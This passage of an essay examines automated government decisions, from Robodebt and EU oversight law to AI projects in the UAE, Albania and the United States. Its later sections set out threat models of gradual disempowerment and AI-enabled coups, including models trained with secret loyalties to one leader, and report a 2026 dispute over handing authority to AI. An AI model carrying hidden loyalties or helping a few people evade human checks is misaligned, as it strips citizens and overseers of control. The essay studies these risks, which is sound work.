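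Experiments have also produced mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them more careful.

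Studies from 2025 found more serious problems:

- Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who got correct advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, and those who got wrong advice on half the cases scored about 73 per cent. Part of that gap may exist because good advice helped the first group, so it doesn't all measure how far bad advice misled the second.
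- Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged, as well as flag them, let more wrong suggestions through. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.
- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

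The result from Beck and colleagues seems the most useful for a benefits office, because it concerns something a manager can change. If disagreeing with the computer takes more work than agreeing, people will disagree less. Shanghai's prosecutors are in this position, because they have to fill in a form when they depart from the AI's recommendation. But none of these studies lasted for years or put the participants' jobs at stake, so they can't show how a real office would behave when its managers want savings.

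Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that because the policies give the impression that somebody is checking, governments can adopt faulty systems more easily, and the blame for errors shifts to front-line staff.

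Robodebt supports the second point, although the review that reassured people was the Ombudsman's, not a clerk's. The scheme would have been easier to attack in 2017 if nobody had investigated it. Human review can still be useful, and Green's argument doesn't show otherwise. Under the old Australian procedure, officers with time and the power to question employers found out what people had earned. But this kind of review is expensive, and governments often automate to save that money.

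### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, a British writer and former bank analyst, calls arrangements like these accountability sinks in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws heavily on Stafford Beer's cybernetics. An accountability sink is a procedure that takes a decision out of any person's hands, so that the people it hurts can't reach anyone able to change it. An airline passenger whose flight is cancelled may shout at the employee at the gate, but that employee didn't set the policy and can't change it, and the complaint never reaches the people who did set it.

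Beer had tried to build a system for Chile that sent a warning to the next level whenever a factory failed to fix a problem in time. Under Robodebt, by contrast, thousands of people reported the same fault, but at each stage somebody dealt with the complaint in a way that kept it from changing the method. The letters had no phone number, and if a claimant reached an officer anyway, the officer had to direct them to the website. When a tribunal member found the method unsound, nobody published the decision, and the department treated it as one person's case.

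Davies thinks organisations often create accountability sinks unintentionally, because nobody can take every decision personally. Rules also protect people from an official's whims, but a fixed rule does the most damage when people have no way to report that it is wrong.

### What the law demands

One of European law's two main provisions on human oversight is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

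The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by adding a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the Dutch risk score could itself count as a decision, especially since a high score suspended a family's payments before anybody reviewed the file.

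Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits count as high-risk. The rules were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

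The Act therefore covers three of the four conditions quite well, but it has no specific provision on how much time reviewers get. An agency could give a trained reviewer a clear explanation, a stop button and nine minutes to decide, and argue that it had complied.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, even if it had run in Europe. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Dividing by 26 is such a rule, so a law that regulates only AI can miss a spreadsheet that does just as much harm. The GDPR does not have this gap, because it covers automated decisions however simple the program.

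### What might work better

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Gathering such evidence needn't take much work. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing 100 cases it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. It could test the system itself on a random sample. If checking a debt properly takes eight hours, checking 200 takes 1,600 hours, or one officer's working year. The estimated share of wrong debts would then be within about seven percentage points of the true figure. A test like this would easily have exposed Robodebt. The department ran pilots in 2015 but launched the full scheme without properly evaluating them.

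Requiring proof would also slow down good systems. Officers working by hand make mistakes too, and some people do receive more than they should. But waiting a year to recover an overpayment does little harm to anybody, while a false debt can do lasting harm within weeks. The case for waiting would be weaker for a system that paid people money they urgently needed.

Appeal rights matter as well, but they help only the people who use them. In Robodebt's pilots about 60 per cent never made contact. It would protect more people to change what happens when somebody doesn't reply, so that silence leaves the agency without a debt until it has found evidence of one. The agency would then have to do the work that Robodebt passed on to claimants, and would probably pursue far fewer small debts. (An AI agent that wrote to employers for payslips might make this cheaper, if anybody could rely on it.)

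The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal publish important appeal decisions and that the department bring them to senior officials' attention. A successful appeal could then help everyone with the same problem. The commission also wanted agencies to explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts.

The third proposal is to let someone outside the agency suspend a system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but not to stop them. A judge can order a halt, but in Australia no case got that far until three years after the full scheme launched. An auditor with the power to suspend debt collection after finding, say, 20 wrong debts in a random sample of 100 could have done so within months.

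Outside bodies still depend on what officials tell them, as the Ombudsman found. The Commission therefore also proposed a legal duty for public servants to assist the Ombudsman, and a rule that legal advice must go to Cabinet with the proposal it concerns. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms now under way protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of the harm. Holmes similarly wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

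Australia is still working on general rules. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government plans its own rules.

Another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has had problems too. It penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", examines potentially unlawful cancellations of payments. It reports that 45 people lost their payments through one type of automated cancellation, which the employment department paused in September 2024. The response was much faster than in Robodebt, and there were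 far fewer errors.

However, the department decided in 2026 to bring back some of the most severe penalties. It promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Green's proposal would require the department to publish that evidence before restoring the penalties.

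## AI in government decisions since 2025, and the argument about losing control

The program behind Robodebt could only divide a year's income by 26, whereas an AI agent could read a claimant's file, write to a former employer, draft a decision and send it. Since 2025 several governments have announced plans for such systems, and two have talked about AI-written laws and an AI minister. So far, governments have announced much more than they have put into use.

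### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, has the most ambitious plans. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws. Newspapers reported that the country would be the first to let AI write its legislation. The system was still in development on 20 November 2026, when the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hoped to offer it to government bodies and legal specialists in 2027.

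The system is meant to connect laws with court judgments, public services and public opinion, and to find gaps and propose drafts. It is also meant to track how each law is enforced and what effect it has, much like the feedback Deutsch described. Specialists will review the drafts, and the country's rulers will still issue the laws.

The government wants to cut the time the whole process takes by up to 70 per cent, which could put pressure on the reviewers. Suppose a law now takes ten months, with four for drafting and six for consultation and review. Even if AI drafted it instantly, the process would be only 40 per cent shorter. To reach 70 per cent, the government would also have to halve the time people spend on consultation and review.

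The UAE's other projects are at different stages:

| Project | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system for drafting laws | April 2025 | In development, due in 2027 |
| AI adviser to the Cabinet | June 2025 | Cabinet approved its use in September 2026 |
| AI agents in half of government | April 2026 | Has a strategy and 17 partners |
| "Mira", an assistant for the public | November 2026 | Due in March 2027 |

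The UAE's AI Cabinet adviser is the closest to real use. Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, assess their likely effects, make recommendations and work with ministers to follow up on decisions. The ministers still decide, but Cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers ever reject the advice.

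The plan for agents is much larger and less advanced. The government launched the strategic part of the project in August 2026, four months after setting its two-year target, with a workshop for about 100 officials, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* lists the aims of the strategy that the Cabinet approved in November, which include training 80,000 federal employees and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90 per cent. It's unclear what the last figure means. If it means 90 per cent fewer errors, someone has to count the errors first, and a ministry with a target to meet has a reason to skew the count in its favour.

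A new UAE decree-law, reported on 8 December, settles who is responsible when federal bodies use AI in making decisions. According to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, AI may assist these bodies but may not exercise their discretionary powers or replace them. People must be told if AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and appeal.

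These protections are useful, and some of them would have helped Robodebt's claimants. But the ban on discretion may cover less than it seems to. Robodebt's division by 26 involved no discretion, and neither did the Dutch rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says that AI-generated decisions need human review, while Al Amir describes oversight "proportionate" to the risks, which could mean checking only a sample of decisions.

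People may be able to check only a sample of the work done by AI agents. UAE federal bodies handled more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. If agents handled half of these and a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would require about 16,000 full-time staff, or a fifth of the 80,000 employees the government wants to train. Most transactions are surely too simple to need ten minutes, so the important choice is which ones to check closely. The Cabinet, which wants agents in half of government by 2028, will make the detailed rules, and the country has no elected parliament that could overrule it.

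### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister for public procurement and that tenders would be "100 per cent free of corruption". At the time, Diella was a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella rather than making the software a minister in the ordinary legal sense, so a person is still accountable for what it does.

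A year later the government was still promising to start using AI in procurement. A headline in *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, reports the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying in October 2026 that this would begin that autumn. The government's own undated account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the target as autumn of the following year. Both statements suggest that Diella was not yet choosing the winners of tenders.

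In November Rama presented a new centralised procurement model that uses AI, according to Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026). He also announced a second assistant, Gjoni. It will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that developed Diella. This doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but the people who build and maintain a procurement system have a lot of influence over it and can still be bribed.

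Corruption can also happen before any AI sees a bid. Suppose an official writes a tender for an ambulance and specifies a length, an engine and a delivery date that only a friend's company can meet. An AI minister that compared the bids fairly would find only one that qualifies and correctly award the contract to the friend. To prevent this, the system would have to flag the specification as suspicious, and somebody would have to be willing to act on the warning. Centralised buying would make such patterns easier to spot, but a corrupt insider would need to influence only one office.

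### Databases and rules in the United States

The United States has not announced an AI minister, but officials there have adopted automated analysis more quickly. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share their unclassified data with one another. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led in practice until that May, sought access to databases across the government. A lower court restricted its access to Social Security records, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the case continued.

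In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, acknowledging that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to compare the data with voter rolls, although the department said it had found no evidence that the group received any data.

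Combining federal records has already affected voters. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security added Social Security data to SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, and let states upload their voter lists in bulk. Texas checked over 18 million voters and announced in October that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Officials in Travis County then found that about a quarter of the voters flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship to another state office. County officials are supposed to write to flagged voters, who can lose their registration if they don't answer within 30 days. As in Robodebt, failing to reply counts against the person, and the error comes from matching records, without advanced AI.

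DOGE also used AI to look for things to cut. In 2025, ProPublica reported on a tool that chose Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. It read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything.

DOGE had far larger plans for regulations. It wanted AI to help remove half of about 200,000 federal rules by January 2026, according to a July 2025 report in The Washington Post. The housing department had used an AI tool to decide on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or about 100 each working day. An employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. By the deadline, agencies had removed far fewer than 100,000 rules.

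AI also helps write new rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's chief lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough."

A human official still signs each rule. American law also usually requires an agency that issues or repeals a rule to publish a proposal, answer the important comments and give reasons that a court can examine. These steps can catch an AI's mistakes if the agency follows them. But in April 2025, Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful, and to skip public comment where the law allows an exception. If an AI tool wrongly classes a rule as unlawful, skipping comment excludes the people most likely to notice the mistake.

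### Gradual disempowerment

In all three countries people still hold the legal power to decide. Some researchers think they could keep it on paper and lose it in practice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which can be set out in five steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and co-operate.
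2. AI will become able to do most of this more cheaply.
3. Companies and countries that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't, so they will replace people even if many would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
5. People will struggle to reverse this, because they would have to use the same institutions to do it. A rich AI-run economy could influence the government that is supposed to regulate it, for example.

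People could lose control even if no machine rebels, nobody plans it, and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Wiener raised a smaller version of this fear, that nobody is in control, when he warned against handing over decisions and forgetting about them.

People could lose leverage over their government if it came to depend less on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and 20 per cent from companies. A general strike cuts off most of its income. If AI takes over most of the work and the shares are reversed, the same strike costs the government only a quarter as much, and it can probably wait until the strikers give up.

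Oil provides a rough test, since a government with large oil revenues also depends less on its citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing oil income generally made them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it became rich from oil, and it kept them. This suggests that a government's need for its people helps to create good institutions but may not be essential to maintaining them.

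Pensioners are another problem for the argument. Most do little paid work, yet they get a lot from democratic governments because they vote. If AI puts everyone in that position, citizens could vote to tax the machines and live on the proceeds. I think this is the best reply to the claim that governments will stop serving people they no longer need, but it assumes that those in power will keep holding elections and obeying the results.

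### Governing without people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument is about people who deliberately take power:

1. Rulers need many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can stop an illegal one.
2. AI could do so much of this work that a ruler needs few of these people.
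3. A leader could have AI systems built to obey only him, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in them during training, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.
4. A few people could then seize power, or keep it after losing an election, where soldiers and officials would once have stopped them.

People who refuse orders can check a leader's power, as happened in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and it was over within about six hours.

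Suppose a leader illegally orders 50 units to shut down a parliament, and the plan fails if any of them refuses. If each unit is 95 per cent likely to obey and they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8 per cent. If AI runs 40 of the units and always obeys, only ten human decisions remain, and the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Replacing human units matters even more in practice, because soldiers watch what others do and one refusal can lead to many.

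But a developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders. If all 40 units used copies of it and the training worked, every unit would refuse. This would be a stronger barrier than 40 nervous officers, but anyone who could secretly alter the model would control every copy. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no single leader or branch of government have sole access to the best systems.

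The cases in China and Australia show that human refusal is often a weak protection. Some officials in Xinjiang made false entries to spare villagers, but many thousands of people still went to the camps. Senior Australian officials knew of legal doubts about Robodebt and let it continue. A ruler can also get rid of reluctant officials without AI. The head of the US government's personnel office estimated that the federal workforce would shrink by about 300,000 in 2025, mostly through voluntary departures. AI would let a government keep functioning after removing reluctant officials.

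Current AI agents could replace officials much sooner than soldiers. They can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and large teams of them can divide up a project, so they could do much of a ministry's reading, drafting and checking. They can't arrest anyone or guard a building, and although drones can kill people, holding a city still takes soldiers. A leader could therefore use agents to misuse tax records or cancel opponents' permits more easily than to send tanks into the street.

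Some people fear that AI will let a few people control everyone else. An override meant to protect against gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control to AI, would help a leader who wanted that kind of power. The two problems can also combine. A country could replace its officials with AI over ten years just to save money, and then elect a leader when there are no officials left who could refuse an order.

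### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will escape human control in either way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. After a new ability appears in the laboratory, organisations still have to turn it into products, adapt to them and work out who is liable when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's jobs to become supervising AI, with audits, limited permissions and ways to shut systems down.

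The Emirati and Albanian projects fit this view well. The UAE's law-drafting system was still unfinished nineteen months after the announcement, although the government is rich and badly wants it. Some of the evidence on AI's abilities also fits. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and GPT-6's simulated voters did worse than ordinary polls in 2026.

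Progress since then has weakened other parts of the argument. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than a comparison with electricity would suggest. Software also spreads faster than wiring, and the US housing department got decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in a fortnight without needing a new building.

Supervision may not keep up either. Suppose 1,000 agents each complete three tasks a day, and each task would take a person eight hours to do and a tenth of that to check. Checking everything would take 300 full-time staff. The office would still save a lot of money compared with hiring 3,000 people to do the tasks, but a manager could save more by employing 30 checkers and letting them skim. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people can stay in control if organisations pay for enough supervision, but Robodebt shows that an organisation may decide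 not to.

### Law and elections

Courts and voters can force a government to pay for checks on its automated systems or to stop using them. A Dutch court ended SyRI, and an Australian court helped to end Robodebt. Neither court needed to understand advanced AI, and cleverer software would not have reduced their power. The legal power to refuse a tender or strike down a rule doesn't depend on analysing it better than a machine can.

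Courts are slow, though. The American tax agency agreed in April 2025 to help immigration officials find people, and in August it gave them about 47,000 addresses. A judge blocked the arrangement only in November. AI agents working day and night could do far more in seven months. The law could compensate by delaying automated actions, for example by keeping a voter on the roll until a person has checked the records. A delay of a few weeks does little harm there because the roll has to be right only on election day.

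Elections are even less precise, because a voter must judge hundreds of things with one vote. Mark Rutte won an election two months after his cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. But a government that expects an election still has a reason to avoid such scandals, and opposition parties have a reason to look for them. The UAE's decree-law may protect individuals who appeal, but no opposition party there can use their complaints to campaign for the Cabinet's removal.

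### Delegation that could improve government

Giving AI a part in decisions can also help people govern themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this with several thousand people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised the leading one, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

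Unlike Beer's dials, this system could process people's reasons, and for many groups at once. The participants still made the decision and could reject every draft. The researchers designed the system to find agreement, so it could not detect when a group agreed on something false. A government that chose the questions could still steer the result.

There is also a good case for using AI to audit procurement. Brazilian federal auditors have for years used a program called Alice to read new tender documents and flag suspicious ones for people to examine. Such a system could catch the ambulance specification that only one company can meet. A modern agent could also compare the specification with every ambulance on the market. A false alarm would waste an hour of an auditor's time, whereas an AI minister that wrongly rejected a bidder could ruin a business.

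Better agents strengthen the case for this kind of delegation, because they can do checks that nobody had time for, such as writing to the employers of every person with a suspected benefit debt. They also make it more tempting to let the same agent make the final decision. In both examples, people can still ignore the AI, and doing so takes no more effort than agreeing with it.

### The dispute of November 2026

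Companies that build AI began to argue publicly about what to hand over to it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November, said that a consensus had developed among some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

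It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and "ordering humans" around. But Mills reported that Amodei expects people to want to "stay in charge" of many decisions, including some that AI would make better. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

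Rivals had already argued the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that people who expect one don't always think it would be good.

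Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his statement that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. He accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while they built much the same products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

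Some of Amodei's rivals hold views closer to his than the quarrel suggests. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", a view hard to distinguish from Amodei's stated position. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). All of these companies want to sell systems that do more work with less supervision, and all would suffer if the public came to believe they wanted machines in charge.

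The two sides were also partly arguing about different claims. Axios's headline was about surrendering free will, while its article was mostly about giving up some decision-making power. Amodei clearly denied the claim about free will, but the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his post did not address his earlier remarks. His denial also doesn't show what some of his employees think, and outsiders cannot check the unnamed sources.

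In his main defence, Amodei said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works well for cars because people broadly agree that a car should arrive without hitting anyone, anybody can count the crashes, and a parliament can still change the speed limit.

It works less well inside a government, where much of governing consists of tasks. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, and said that the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision. Issuing one licence is a task, but issuing all of them, drafting the rules for them and reporting to the Cabinet on how well the rules work is a large part of what a trade ministry does. A government could hand these tasks to AI one at a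 time, each for a good reason, without ever voting on whether AI should govern.
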